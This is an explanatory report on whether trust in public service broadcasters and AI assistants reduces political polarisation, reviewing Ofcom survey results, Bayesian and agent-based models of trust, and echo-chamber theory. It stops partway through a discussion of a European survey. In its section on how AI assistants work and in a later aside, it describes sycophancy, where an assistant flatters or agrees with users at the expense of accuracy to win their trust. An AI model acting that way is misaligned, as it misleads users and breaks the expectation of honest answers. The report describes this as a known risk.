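# Does trust in a source reduce political polarisation? Evidence from broadcasters and AI assistants

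## What the question asks, and the terms it depends on

A public service broadcaster (PSB) is a broadcaster, such as the BBC, with a legal duty to serve the whole public. Ofcom's *The relationship between the use of PSBs for news and societal outcomes* (2025) found that people in the United Kingdom who get their news from PSBs tend to be somewhat less polarised than people who do not. A common interpretation is that trust in a transparent and reliable source brings people together.

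Some commentators hope for the same effect from AI assistants, meaning conversational products such as ChatGPT or Claude that run on a general-purpose language model. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, likens them to American network television news from the 1950s to the 1990s, when three channels gave most of the country roughly the same account of events. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Asia Times, wishes for a "Digital Walter Cronkite", after the CBS newsreader of that era. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, put survey questions to the most widely used chatbots and judged them "depolarising and technocratising". The psychologists William Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, would like this to be true but doubt it.

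The hope that a shared source will reduce polarisation depends mostly on many people using it and hearing much the same thing. They can use it without trusting it, and Matthews concedes that someone who asks an assistant a question need not defer to the answer. The broadcaster research has a similar gap, since most of it measures who watches rather than who believes what they hear.

### Three kinds of polarisation

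Affective polarisation is dislike of people on the other political side, compared with feelings towards one's own. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, describes the usual measure, a "feeling thermometer". Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the other party's rating from that of the respondent's own party. In American election surveys, the average gap grew from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mainly because people came to like the other party less. Other surveys ask how people would feel about a child marrying across party lines. Objections fall sharply when the question adds that the future in-law hardly cares about politics, so part of what looks like hostility to a party may be reluctance to hear about politics.

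Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups in their positions on policy, such as how high taxes should be.

Belief polarisation is growing disagreement about a matter of fact, and it can happen even when everyone has seen the same evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe the classic case, in which two people with opposing beliefs see the same data and both become more confident. Suppose one person thinks it 60% likely that a policing scheme cut crime, and another thinks it 40% likely. After reading the same evaluation, they end at 70% and 30%. If they had ended at 75% and 45%, the gap would also have grown, but both estimates would have risen. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) does not count that as polarisation, because its definition requires beliefs to move apart in opposite directions.

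These three kinds of polarisation do not always occur together. Two parties may agree that hospital waiting lists have doubled, and agree on what to spend to shorten them, while each regards the other's voters as selfish and dishonest. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that parties in the Netherlands differ a good deal on policy without much hostility, while in Montenegro and Serbia hostility is severe although the main parties are largely moderate. An experiment can also change one kind of polarisation without detectably changing another. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a partner from the opposing party who agreed with the participant lowered affective polarisation by about 4.8 points. The change in attitude polarisation was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

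Any description of people as "less polarised" should specify the kind of polarisation. Accurate news bears most directly on beliefs about facts, but the polarisation Ofcom measured was dislike, so the claim that accurate news reduces it needs a further argument.

### Trust, and whether a source deserves it

People choose what to watch, so the audiences of different sources already differ before they tune in. Selective exposure means choosing sources that fit the views one already holds, and cross-cutting exposure means encountering sources or arguments from the other side. Researchers disagree about how common selective exposure is. Iyengar and colleagues cite some studies that find it and others in which Americans mostly pick ideologically neutral material.

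Source trust is how reliable a person thinks a source is. People express it in what they say about the source and in how much they rely on it, and the two may differ. Someone who tells a pollster that the media always lie may still rely on a broadcaster's weather forecast. Survey answers also depend on the question. The Reuters Institute's *What we think we know and what we want to know*, a review of research on trust in news that includes interviews with journalists, notes that people rate "the news" in general lower than the news they regularly use. Some researchers count only judgements of accuracy as trust, while others include a feeling that the journalists are on one's side.

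Trustworthiness is a source's actual reliability, as shown by its record, whereas trust is an attitude of the audience. Agreement isn't a measure of trustworthiness either, because a population can converge on a false view, as Smith concedes in a note to his hopeful article.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with a source's actual reliability on the kind of question asked. The idea comes from John Lee and Katrina See's work on automation, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) applies it to language models. Overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability justifies, and undertrust is relying on it too little, which is also harmful because the person misses good answers. The kind of question matters because few sources are equally good at everything. If a source is right 95 times in 100 about national election results but 60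 times in 100 about local planning rules, a user who expects it to be right 80% of the time on both undertrusts it on elections and overtrusts it on planning.

### Three claims about what trust does

The sentence "trust in the broadcaster reduces polarisation" can mean at least three things, and people often slide between them.

- **Trust itself lowers polarisation.** Here trust is a direct cause: raise it, change nothing else, and polarisation falls. Perhaps a person who believes that the country has a fair referee finds opponents less threatening, even without watching the news.
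- **Trust changes what exposure does.** Here trust is a moderator, a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. The same bulletin moves a viewer who believes it and leaves a sceptic where they were.
- **Trust leads people to use the source, and the use does the work.** Here use is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome. Trust still matters, but only because it gets people to switch on.

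The three explanations have different practical consequences. If trust reduces polarisation directly, a publicity campaign that raised trust would help even if nobody watched more news. If trust is a moderator, the campaign would help only people who watch, and only if what they watch is itself depolarising. If using the source is what reduces polarisation, trust is unnecessary, and showing the bulletin on screens in every railway station might work just as well.

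Testing moderation requires a statistical interaction, which is simpler than it sounds. Imagine that the thermometer gap averages 50 degrees among people who never watch the broadcaster, whether they trust it or not. Among people who distrust it, those who watch have a gap of 49. Among people who trust it, those who watch have a gap of 44. Watching goes with a drop of 1 degree for the distrustful and 6 for the trusting, and the difference between those two drops, 5 degrees, is the interaction. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the regression is:

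gap = 50 − 1 × watches − 0 × trusts − 5 × (watches × trusts)

In this invented country, trust has no effect on its own (its coefficient is zero), but the effect of watching depends almost entirely on it. A researcher who recorded only watching would find an average effect between 1 and 6 and miss this pattern. The researcher therefore needs separate measures of trust and use, and enough people in all four groups. With groups of equal size, estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect of watching takes about four times as many people. Assigning viewing at random helps a great deal, but the difference between people with high and low trust might still be due to something correlated with trust, such as education or party. To rule that out, the researcher has to vary trust at random as well.

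The interaction between trust and exposure may increase polarisation rather than reduce it. In the experiment behind *The Fake News Effect* (2020), participants guessed the answers to factual questions and then saw a message that the truth was higher or lower than their guess. On political topics, they followed messages more when the messages favoured their party. This difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how much they trusted each message's source. Trust was changing the effect of exposure, much as the moderation claim requires, but participants placed more trust in the sources of messages that favoured their party, and the result was more disagreement.

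The direct claim is the hardest to test because a researcher has to raise trust while holding use constant, and people who come to trust a source will probably use it more. The cleanest test would measure polarisation among people who do not use the source at all, before and after something changes their opinion of it.

If trust affects polarisation by changing how much people use a source, the change in trust must come before the change in use, and a single survey cannot show that order. *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust* surveyed 1,294 people four times around the 2022 French election. It used a statistical model that accounts for each person's stable habits to test whether someone who trusts an outlet more than usual in one wave uses it more than usual in the next. It found that trust reinforced use. This supports the link from trust to use but leaves open whether use affects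 polarisation. The best evidence for that would be an experiment that assigns people to watch an outlet.

Causation can also run the other way. Holtrup, Henke and colleagues (2023), in *The Reciprocal Effects of Perceived Accuracy and Trust in News Media*, surveyed 952 people twice around the 2021 German election. For the media that people used themselves, trust and perceived accuracy reinforced each other, and use influenced both. Calmer people may also prefer calmer news, which Ofcom acknowledges it cannot rule out.

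The claims are also compatible. In *Media use and societal perceptions*, Strömbäck and Shehata (2022) use a four-wave Swedish panel and treat trust both as an influence on which news people choose and as a moderator of how that news affects them. The study is a good template for the analysis, but it measured how people saw the state of health care and schools, so it is only indirect evidence about polarisation.

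### Why transparent and reliable are separate properties

A source is transparent if outsiders can see how it reached what it published, including who supplied its information, what it checked and what it later corrected. It is reliable if what it publishes is usually right. A source can have either quality without the other: a forecaster who publishes every formula may still miss half the storms, and a doctor who never explains her diagnoses may still get them right. Transparency lets people find out whether a source is reliable, but only if someone examines what the source discloses.

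Neither property guarantees trust. The Reuters Institute warns that better journalistic standards may not raise trust if people who glimpse a story on social media never see the improvement, and it calls the evidence on transparency initiatives "murky". It also lists partisanship among the strongest predictors of distrust. Felipe Harmata, a news supervisor in Brazil, told its interviewers that when audiences "like the fact, they like us". If he is right, a broadcaster that reports accurately will regularly annoy some people.

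People can also trust a source that is unreliable. Ryser and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted AI answers that contained references, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. Trust typically dropped only when people checked them. A list of references makes an answer look transparent, but it provides transparency only if the references exist and support the answer.

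### How an AI assistant produces an answer

A language model is a very large network of numbers that a company first trains to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The company then trains it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to respond usefully to requests. When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Without web search, the model doesn't look up facts but answers from patterns learned in training, so its answer may be out of date or may be a hallucination, a false statement that sounds plausible. With web search, the software also sends queries to a search engine and gives the model the text it finds. The model then writes its answer from the question and the pages together, usually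 with links. This allows current answers that the user can check, though the search may return a poor page and the model may misreport a good one. With or without search, the model also uses the earlier conversation, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers. Training on ratings can also encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Matthews gives sycophancy as the main reason to doubt his own forecast, since an assistant that adjusts its answers to please each user would not give them the shared account of events that network television once did.

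## Models of how trust in a source changes disagreement

Suppose a broadcaster reports that a policing scheme cut crime, and two people hear the report. One of them, the sceptic, had put the chance that the scheme worked at 0.2. The other, the believer, had put it at 0.8. How far each should move depends on how reliable each takes the broadcaster to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount. Its simplest version uses odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

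posterior odds = prior odds × r / (1 − r)

The prior and posterior odds are a person's odds that the claim is true before and after the report. The reliability the person grants the source, r, is the chance they give it of reporting "true" when the claim is true. The formula assumes that the source is equally good at recognising false claims. Someone who grants r = 0.9 therefore expects the source to report "true" nine times as often for a true claim as for a false one, so a report of "true" multiplies their odds by nine.

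The sceptic starts with odds of 0.25 and the believer with odds of 4. If both grant r = 0.9, their odds become 2.25 and 36, or probabilities of 0.69 and 0.97. The gap between their probabilities falls from 0.60 to 0.28. The table shows what happens if the believer still grants 0.9 but the sceptic grants less.

| Reliability the sceptic grants | Sceptic after the report | Believer after the report | Gap |
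|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

At r = 0.5, the sceptic thinks the broadcaster is right half the time and ignores its report, so only the believer becomes more confident in the claim. At r = 0.4, the sceptic thinks the broadcaster is wrong more often than right and treats its report as evidence against the claim, so the two people move in opposite directions. Only the second case meets the strict definition of belief polarisation, but it widens the gap just slightly more than the first.

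Trust works here purely as a moderator: if there is no report, it does nothing at all.

Shared trust in a source can widen a disagreement before narrowing it. Suppose two people give a claim probabilities of 0.01 and 0.2, and both trust the source at r = 0.9. One report supporting the claim takes them to 0.08 and 0.69, so the gap grows from 0.19 to 0.61. A second report brings the gap to 0.50, a third to 0.11 and a fourth to 0.01. A report that two people trust equally multiplies both their odds by the same number. The ratio between their odds therefore never changes, just as the believer's odds stayed at 16 times the sceptic's after the broadcaster's report. The two probabilities come together only because neither can rise above 1.

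Shared trust therefore brings convergence over many informative reports, but not at every step. If the sceptic and the believer both set r at only 0.6, one report narrows their gap from 0.60 to 0.58. The reports must also be independent, since four bulletins that repeat the same press release provide only as much evidence as one.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the report is true. If the scheme actually did nothing, the sceptic and the believer still end at 0.69 and 0.97, closer to each other but further from the truth. If a source is usually wrong about some subject and everyone trusts it at 0.9, its audience will eventually agree on something false.

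### Judging a source by whether it agrees with you

The formula takes r as given, but people have to estimate it. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, begin with the easy case of a new pregnancy test. The maker tries it on many women, waits to see who is pregnant, and counts the hits and false alarms. People can do something similar with weather forecasts. They can't do it with most news, because many claims concern a single event, such as whether Oswald murdered Kennedy, and few people ever learn the answer except from other sources.

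The two remaining strategies are to assume that sources in general are moderately reliable, without revising that assumption, or to judge a source by how plausible its claims sound. If a stranger insists that the Earth is flat, a listener who judges by plausibility becomes very slightly more inclined to believe it, but also trusts the stranger less. Some philosophers have defended judging by plausibility as the rational way to treat testimony, and Hahn and colleagues cite experiments in which people do it.

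When people judge a source by how plausible its reports seem, the same report can raise one person's trust and lower another's, even if neither wants a particular answer. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that the policing scheme worked, and the believer thinks there is an 80% chance. Both think the broadcaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). The broadcaster then reports that the scheme worked. By the sceptic's estimate, a good source had only a 26% chance of reporting this (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), while a useless one had a 50% chance. The sceptic's probability that the broadcaster is good therefore falls from 50% to 34%, while the believer's rises to 60% by the same reasoning. Their beliefs about the scheme still move slightly closer, from 60 percentage points apart to 53. But on the next question, the sceptic will expect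 the broadcaster to be right 64% of the time, and the believer will expect it to be right 74% of the time.

Hahn and colleagues simulated such people as groups of 30, 60 or 90 agents who started undecided about one claim. Over 50 steps, the agents received occasional evidence that was right 55%, 66% or 75% of the time, and those who became confident enough sometimes told their neighbours. Agents in some groups revised their trust by plausibility, while those in others kept it fixed at 0.66. Each agent also had a "shadow" that received the same evidence but never talked to anyone. The researchers counted a group as polarised if at least one member was almost certain the claim was true and another was almost certain it was false.

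Agents that did not talk to each other ("shadows") never polarised when their trust in sources was fixed, but revising that trust according to how plausible they found each source's claims was enough to polarise them. Conversation also produced polarisation among agents with fixed trust. Combining conversation with revised trust had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, especially in larger networks. Average accuracy hardly differed between agents with fixed trust and those that revised it.

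Agents with fixed trust polarised even though they could not learn to distrust anybody, which counts against the view that equal trust is enough to prevent polarisation. They polarised because clusters of neighbours kept confirming one another's early mistakes, and each agent treated what its neighbours said as independent evidence. However, the simulation has no broadcaster, and evidence reaches each agent separately, so the result applies more to talk among neighbours than to people who all watch the same bulletin.

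Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, bring in news outlets and political bias. The people in their model follow a long series of issues, such as whether masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. On each issue a person has a hunch, from reasoning or from direct experience, and also hears a report from an outlet. Nobody ever learns the truth, so people judge an outlet by how well its reports match their hunches over time. The crucial assumption is that people believe their hunches to be free of political bias, when in fact the hunches lean slightly to one side. In the simplest version of the model, trust settles at:

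trust in the outlet = outlet's accuracy + (person's bias × outlet's bias) / accuracy of the person's hunches

Accuracy is a correlation with the truth, and bias is a correlation with the conservative position, so a liberal bias is negative. If a conservative's hunches have an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1, their trust in a neutral outlet with an accuracy of 0.6 is 0.6, the level its accuracy warrants. Their trust in a conservative outlet with an accuracy of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6 is 0.4 + (0.1 × 0.6) / 0.2 = 0.7, so they trust the less accurate outlet more. For a liberal with the same accuracy and the opposite bias, trust is 0.1 in the conservative outlet and 0.7 in an equally accurate outlet with a bias of −0.6.

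This small bias has a large effect because the hunches are poor. Even a perfect outlet would match them with a correlation of only 0.2. People know this, so they infer much greater accuracy from a slightly better match. If the conservative's hunches had an accuracy of 0.5, the conservative outlet would earn a trust of only 0.52, and the conservative would trust the neutral outlet more.

People in the model also misjudge which way outlets lean. Once they know which side favours which position, the conservative in the example sees the neutral outlet as leaning left, with a perceived bias of −0.35, and the liberal sees it as leaning right by the same amount. An unbiased broadcaster should therefore expect complaints from both sides, though such complaints do not prove that it is unbiased.

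What happens to disagreement depends on which outlets exist. A monopoly outlet that earns more when its audience trusts it does best to be accurate and neutral, because any slant would lose as much trust on one side as it gained on the other. Everyone then hears the same reports and trusts them equally, and disagreement is zero, although people with biased hunches still trust the outlet less than they should. When new outlets can enter cheaply, some of them cater to each side's bias, and if people's bias is at least as large as their accuracy, disagreement reaches at least half of its possible maximum. (An AI assistant with a tendency to sycophancy could win trust in much the same way, one user at a time.)

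This is about the best theoretical support for the hope that a shared source reduces polarisation, but the reduction depends on the lack of a more trusted alternative, not on trust in the shared source itself. In the worked example, the conservative trusts the neutral outlet at 0.6 whether or not it has competitors, and leaves when another source earns 0.7. If the model is right, a broadcaster's trust score means little unless we also know how much its audience trusts the alternatives.

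Following several outlets does not reliably reduce disagreement either. Suppose there is a left-wing, a neutral and a right-wing outlet. People with a slight bias who can follow only one all choose the neutral outlet. If they can follow all three, each person weights the reports to fit their own hunches, and disagreement rises. People with a stronger bias would choose a partisan outlet if they could follow only one, and following all three lowers disagreement among them.

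All this depends on people using their own hunches to learn whom to trust. Gentzkow and colleagues show that biased hunches would not polarise people whose trust was fixed in advance. In the experiment reported in *The Fake News Effect*, participants placed more trust in messages that favoured their party, which is at least consistent with people learning whom to trust from their hunches.

### Simulations that disagree about trust

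Other researchers have simulated societies in which opinions spread from person to person and trust determines how far, with conflicting results.

*Trust in the CODA model* (Martins, 2018) reports that populations of agents that began with high trust ended in complete agreement, while those that began with low trust split into two opposed camps. In CODA, short for "continuous opinions and discrete actions", each agent holds a graded opinion but shows others only which of two options it prefers. Each agent also keeps a running estimate of whether each other agent is trustworthy (right more often than wrong) or useless (wrong more often than right). If it thinks another agent is probably useless, it moves away from that agent's choice, as the sceptic did at r = 0.4. Agents that started with moderate opinions could reach agreement at levels of trust that left those with extreme starting opinions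 divided.

In Martins's model, opinions shifted long before trust did, because each agent had to learn about every other agent one meeting at a time. If a trusting population did not agree quickly, opinions hardened, agents learned to distrust those who disagreed with them, and the split became permanent. The agents respond only to one another, not to outside evidence, and a trusting population can settle on either option.

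Schmidt, Zollo and colleagues (2018), in *Polarization Rank*, modelled readers and news pages on Facebook and found that polarisation first fell and then rose as trust increased. Simulated readers liked only pages whose editorial line was close to their own opinion, and trust determined how far those pages then pulled that opinion. The researchers linked pages that had readers in common and counted the communities that formed. The count peaked when average trust was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They interpreted the lower counts at very low and very high trust as polarisation, and concluded that some scepticism helps. In their abstract, however, they say that trust in the "information broadcaster" works against polarisation.

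Some of the confusion comes from the measure. The number of communities falls both when readers gather in two hostile camps and when they all gather in one, so the count alone cannot distinguish polarisation from consensus. The simulation is a reason to doubt that more trust always changes disagreement in the same direction, but it is weak evidence for any particular amount of scepticism.

Both of these models put trust on a single scale from none to complete. Masoumi, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Regimes of Influence under Trust-Distrust Gating*, score trust and distrust separately, because a person can respect an expert's credentials and still suspect the expert's motives. For example, a listener with trust of 0.8 and distrust of 0.5 in a source has the same net trust (0.3) as a listener with trust of 0.4 and distrust of 0.1, but is much more conflicted. Simulated agents listen to a source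 only if their net trust is high enough and their conflict is low enough. If either threshold is too strict, the network breaks into groups that never converge.

The researchers also tested the effect of prominent sources by giving the best-connected agents the most extreme opinions on one side and having everyone else trust well-connected agents more. When agents were choosy about net trust, the population's consensus moved towards the prominent agents. When agents were choosy about conflict, it moved away from them, because agents stopped listening to sources they both trusted and distrusted. National broadcasters may well be sources that people both trust and distrust. A survey with a single trust scale could give the same score to someone with strong feelings both ways about a broadcaster and someone with weak ones, even if only one of them would listen to it.

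Restoring trust could also leave polarisation roughly unchanged in a society that works like the model in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (Malhotra, 2026). The model treats trust as a stock that the whole population shares, like the fish in a fishery. Attention to credible content replenishes the stock and attention to misinformation depletes it. The balance between the two determined how much trust the population ended up with, but whether it polarised depended mainly on how readily agents replaced contacts who differed from them with like-minded ones. The network stayed fairly well mixed both when trust was very high and when it collapsed.

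A single source for everyone can also have drawbacks. In *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers*, Hu, Li and Tan (2021) model people who must choose between two options, such as two candidates, and who each favour one by default. They can follow the news themselves or hear it from friends who did. The sources never lie, but people have limited attention and may miss the message. Each person does best to follow an outlet that reports only when their own candidate is the worse one, since no other news would change their vote.

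Hu and colleagues then replace the one-sided outlets with a "mega source" that reports whichever candidate is better. Everyone can now pass on news useful to either side, which in effect doubles the number of friends a person might hear it from. People therefore follow the source less and rely on their friends more. In a large society, so little news then comes directly from the source that everyone, on average, loses more from bad decisions than they did with the one-sided outlets.

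This result is about attention rather than trust, since everyone in the model believes every message. The mega source could still reduce polarisation while leaving people worse informed. People who hear nothing from a one-sided outlet take the silence as good news about their own candidate and grow more confident, whereas silence from the mega source isn't evidence either way, so their beliefs don't change.

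These simulations conflict partly because they define trust differently. Trust is a judgement of other individuals in one model, the pull of congenial pages in another and a common pool in a third. None of them includes dislike of the other side, which Ofcom measured.

A model can show that a mechanism is sufficient for an outcome under certain assumptions. The agents in Hahn and colleagues' simulation polarise even though they have no motives or party loyalties, so polarisation alone does not prove wishful thinking. The models also provide counterexamples to the general rule that more trust means less polarisation. How often and how strongly a mechanism operates among real people depends on quantities that the models mostly assume, such as the accuracy and bias of people's hunches, so the models are more useful as a guide to what to measure. For example, if Gentzkow and colleagues are right,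 trust in outlets should divide most sharply on issues where people have the least reliable knowledge of their own.

### Echo chambers and managed distrust

In the models above, trust breaks down without anyone intending it. The philosopher Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, focuses more on groups that cultivate distrust, often on purpose. He distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. For example, someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics may hear all about new developments in opera but not that the country is sliding into fascism. An echo chamber is a community that gives its members reasons to distrust outsiders and requires them to accept those reasons in order to belong. Exposure to the missing voices bursts a bubble, but members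 of an echo chamber may hear those voices every day and dismiss them.

His main example comes from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh constantly attacked the mainstream media and gave his listeners explanations of opposing views that discredited the people who held them. According to Jamieson and Cappella, the listeners' beliefs could survive frequent contact with the other side.

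Nguyen argues that contact can even strengthen an echo chamber, through what the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential pre-emption. Suppose a leader warns followers that the national broadcaster will deny what the group believes. The followers now expect a denial whether or not their beliefs are true, which amounts to setting r at 0.5, so the denial doesn't change those beliefs. It does fulfil the leader's prediction. If the followers think the denial was certain if the leader's story is true and had a 50% chance otherwise, Bayes' rule doubles the odds they give to the story.

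Intelligent, diligent people can fall into this pattern too. Nguyen describes a teenager who grows up in an echo chamber and then energetically investigates the outside world, checking each new source against what trusted people have taught. This diligence makes matters worse, because every check strengthens the teenager's belief that outsiders are unreliable. The teenager is also judging sources by agreement, but against a worse standard. Gentzkow and colleagues allow for this, noting that the standard in their model could be a parent, the Bible or a news outlet that a person trusts strongly from the start.

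Several studies have called echo chambers a myth because liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites and spend similar amounts of time on them. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, not echo chambers, since people can visit a site without trusting it. Similarly, a broadcaster's large audience in every party does not show that members of every party trust it.

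His claim that exposure is useless or worse inside an echo chamber is empirical, but he supports it with only a handful of cases. He does not estimate how many people live in such communities, and most people who distrust a broadcaster may do so mildly and without a leader to tell them why. The claim could be tested by showing people a broadcaster's news. If he is right, this should change the minds of those who had simply never watched it, and do nothing or backfire among those who had learned to distrust it.

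He proposes repairing trust before supplying facts, and his example is Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father raised Black to lead the movement. Almost everyone at college shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited Black to his Shabbat dinners and over time won Black's trust. Black then spent years rebuilding a view of the world from sources the movement had taught its members to despise. This is a single case, and friendship may have reduced dislike as much as distrust. It is also hard to see how a broadcaster could build trust in a similar way.

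## Surveys of people who use and trust public broadcasters

People who use or trust a public broadcaster tend to be less polarised. Nearly all the evidence for this association comes from surveys. Few of them measure both trust in the broadcaster and polarisation, and those with the best measures of polarisation tend to leave out trust.

### The Ofcom study

Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasting, analysed 2,557 interviews with members of two panels belonging to the polling company Ipsos. The interviews took place in July and August 2022 and covered about 70 news sources. Ofcom counted as a user anyone who had got any news in the past month from the BBC, ITV, Channel 4 or Channel 5, whether on television, on the radio or online. One bulletin was enough. For each outcome, it then fitted a regression of this form:

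outcome = α + β × (used a public broadcaster) + γ × (other sources used) + δ × (personal characteristics) + error

The coefficient of interest, β, measures the difference between users and non-users who are alike in everything else the equation includes. The other sources are commercial television and radio, newspapers and magazines, social media, and other online sources, each with its own γ. The personal characteristics include age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, employment and region. Including age means that if older people watch more BBC news and also mind their opponents less, the effect of age is not attributed to the BBC. The regression can't adjust for variables it leaves out, however, and the characteristics Ofcom names do not include party, ideology or interest in politics.

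Ofcom measured affective polarisation in two ways. It asked respondents whether they agreed that it is hard to be friends with people who hold opposing views about Brexit, and asked the same about people who vote for an opposing party. It also calculated "relative dislike", a score from 0 to 100 for how much more respondents disliked the other side than their own.

| Measure of polarisation | Difference for users of any public broadcaster | Difference for users of the BBC |
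|---|---|---|
| Hard to be friends, opposing Brexit view | −5.6 percentage points (28.6% to 23.0%) | −4.0 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| Hard to be friends, opposing party | −6.0 percentage points (39.2% to 33.2%) | −2.7 percentage points (not significant) |
| Relative dislike over Brexit | −3.7 points out of 100 (not significant) | −5.1 points out of 100 |
| Relative dislike over party | −4.0 points out of 100 (not significant) | −8.2 points out of 100 |

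The percentages are the regression's predictions for otherwise similar people. (Ofcom's text gives the difference for opposing parties as 3.1 points, but this is a slip. Its table gives 6.0, which is the difference between 39.2 and 33.2.)

These differences are modest. Out of 100 people who get no news from public broadcasters, about 29 would find it hard to be friends with someone on the other side of the Brexit debate, compared with 23 out of 100 similar people who do get news from them. Ofcom found no clear difference in relative dislike between users and non-users. The two groups may still differ, because the estimate for Brexit is compatible with anything from a drop of about 9 points to a rise of about 2.

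The results for the BBC are weaker than the overall results on the friendship questions but stronger on relative dislike. One possible explanation is that people who watch ITV's news but never the BBC's count as users in the middle column and as non-users in the last. If people who avoid the BBC in particular are unusually hostile to the other side, counting them as non-users would make the BBC's audience look less hostile by comparison. The BBC's news might also have a larger effect than ITV's. In the same regressions, using ITV, Channel 4 or Channel 5 had no clear association with any of the four measures.

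Ofcom reran the analysis with other definitions of use. Respondents who got a larger share of their news from public broadcasters were less polarised on all four measures, although the evidence for relative dislike over Brexit was weak. When Ofcom used frequency of viewing instead, only the link with relative dislike over party was statistically significant. Respondents who named a public broadcaster as their most important news source scored about 6 points lower on relative dislike over party, with no clear difference on either Brexit measure. Naming a source as most important is the study's closest thing to a measure of trust because it shows reliance, but people can rely on a channel out of habit.

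People who got their news mostly from television were less polarised on all four measures than people who got it mostly from social media. This difference may have more to do with social media than with broadcasters, because people who relied mostly on news aggregators, which collect stories from many outlets, also scored almost 9 points lower on relative dislike over party. In the main regression, social media use was associated with 7.4 points more of this dislike, a larger difference than the one for public broadcasters.

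Impartiality alone does not explain the pattern well either. Commercial stations in Britain must follow the same code on accuracy and impartiality as the BBC, and Ofcom found no association between using them and any of the polarisation measures. The category is mixed, since it groups Sky News with CNN, Al Jazeera and GB News. Still, if hearing impartial news were enough to reduce hostility, these stations' audiences should probably show some sign of it too.

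The study measured trust, but only in the government, local councils, the National Health Service, the police and judges. Users of public broadcasters rated their trust in these institutions at 6.36 out of 10 on average, against 5.72 for non-users. They also outscored non-users on a news quiz, by about as much as graduates outscored people whose highest qualification was the GCSE, the exam that English pupils take at 16. The survey had no question about trust in the BBC, so the study can't show whether the people who believed the news were the ones who were less polarised.

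### Audiences that cross party lines

A broadcaster can give a country a shared account of events only if people of different politics hear it. In the Netherlands they apparently do. Bos, Kruikemeier and de Vreese (2016), in *Nation Binding*, surveyed 2,833 people and used a statistical method to sort them into four groups by their media habits. They found some sign of people choosing news that matched their politics, but the audience for public broadcasting news cut across every social and political divide. A fairly large group had opted out of news altogether, so a shared bulletin could do little for them.

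Public broadcasters may also bring opposing views to people who would not look for them. People interested in politics usually come across more opposing views than others do. Castro-Herrero, Nir and Skovsgaard (2018), in *Bridging Gaps in Cross-Cutting Media Exposure*, compared 27 European Union countries, using a survey of 27,079 people and the content of 48,983 news stories. The gap in exposure between the most and least politically interested people was smaller in countries with stronger public broadcasters. This fits the idea that public broadcasters show everyone both sides, but the gap could also shrink because the most interested people see fewer opposing views. Exposure to opposing views is also not the same as goodwill towards the people who hold them.

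In *Public Service Media as an Antidote to Polarization* (2024), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of public broadcasters, makes the stronger claim that countries with robust public media are better equipped to combat polarisation. The EBU also reports in *Trust in Public Service Media* (2024) that trust in these broadcasters "correlates" with less polarisation, and that their news is the most trusted in over 90% of European markets.

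The EBU represents the organisations that this conclusion favours, which doesn't make the correlations wrong but is a reason to examine them carefully. Countries with well-funded, trusted broadcasters may also be richer, less corrupt and less unequal, and any of these differences might explain their lower polarisation. The EBU's *Public Service Media Heatmap 2030* (2026) reports that political polarisation in Europe has risen by 50% since 2005, with the sharpest increases in historically stable regions. If those regions include the countries with the strongest broadcasters, which seems likely, strong broadcasters did not prevent the rise, although they may have slowed it.

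### A survey that tested three roles for trust

*The Trust Factor* (De Coninck, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2023) is the closest anyone has come to testing the rival claims about trust side by side. It uses a 2021 survey of 10,599 people aged 25 to 65 in Austria, Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Respondents said how often they followed several types of news and how much they trusted each type. The outcome was how threatening they found refugees, for example whether they thought refugees increased crime or undermined the country's culture.

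Worry about refugees is not a measure of polarisation. If everyone became equally worried, the population would be more fearful but no more divided. The study is useful mainly for what it shows about trust and use when a survey measures both.

The researchers fitted one model in which trust leads to use, and another in which use leads to trust. They report standardised coefficients, so a value of 0.1 means that a rise of one standard deviation in one variable goes with a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in the other. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average.)

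For public television, trust strongly predicted watching (0.472), but watching was associated with very slightly more perceived threat (0.022). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect association between trust and threat, through watching, of about +0.01. This is close to zero and positive, whereas it would be negative if trust reduced perceived threat by getting people to watch.

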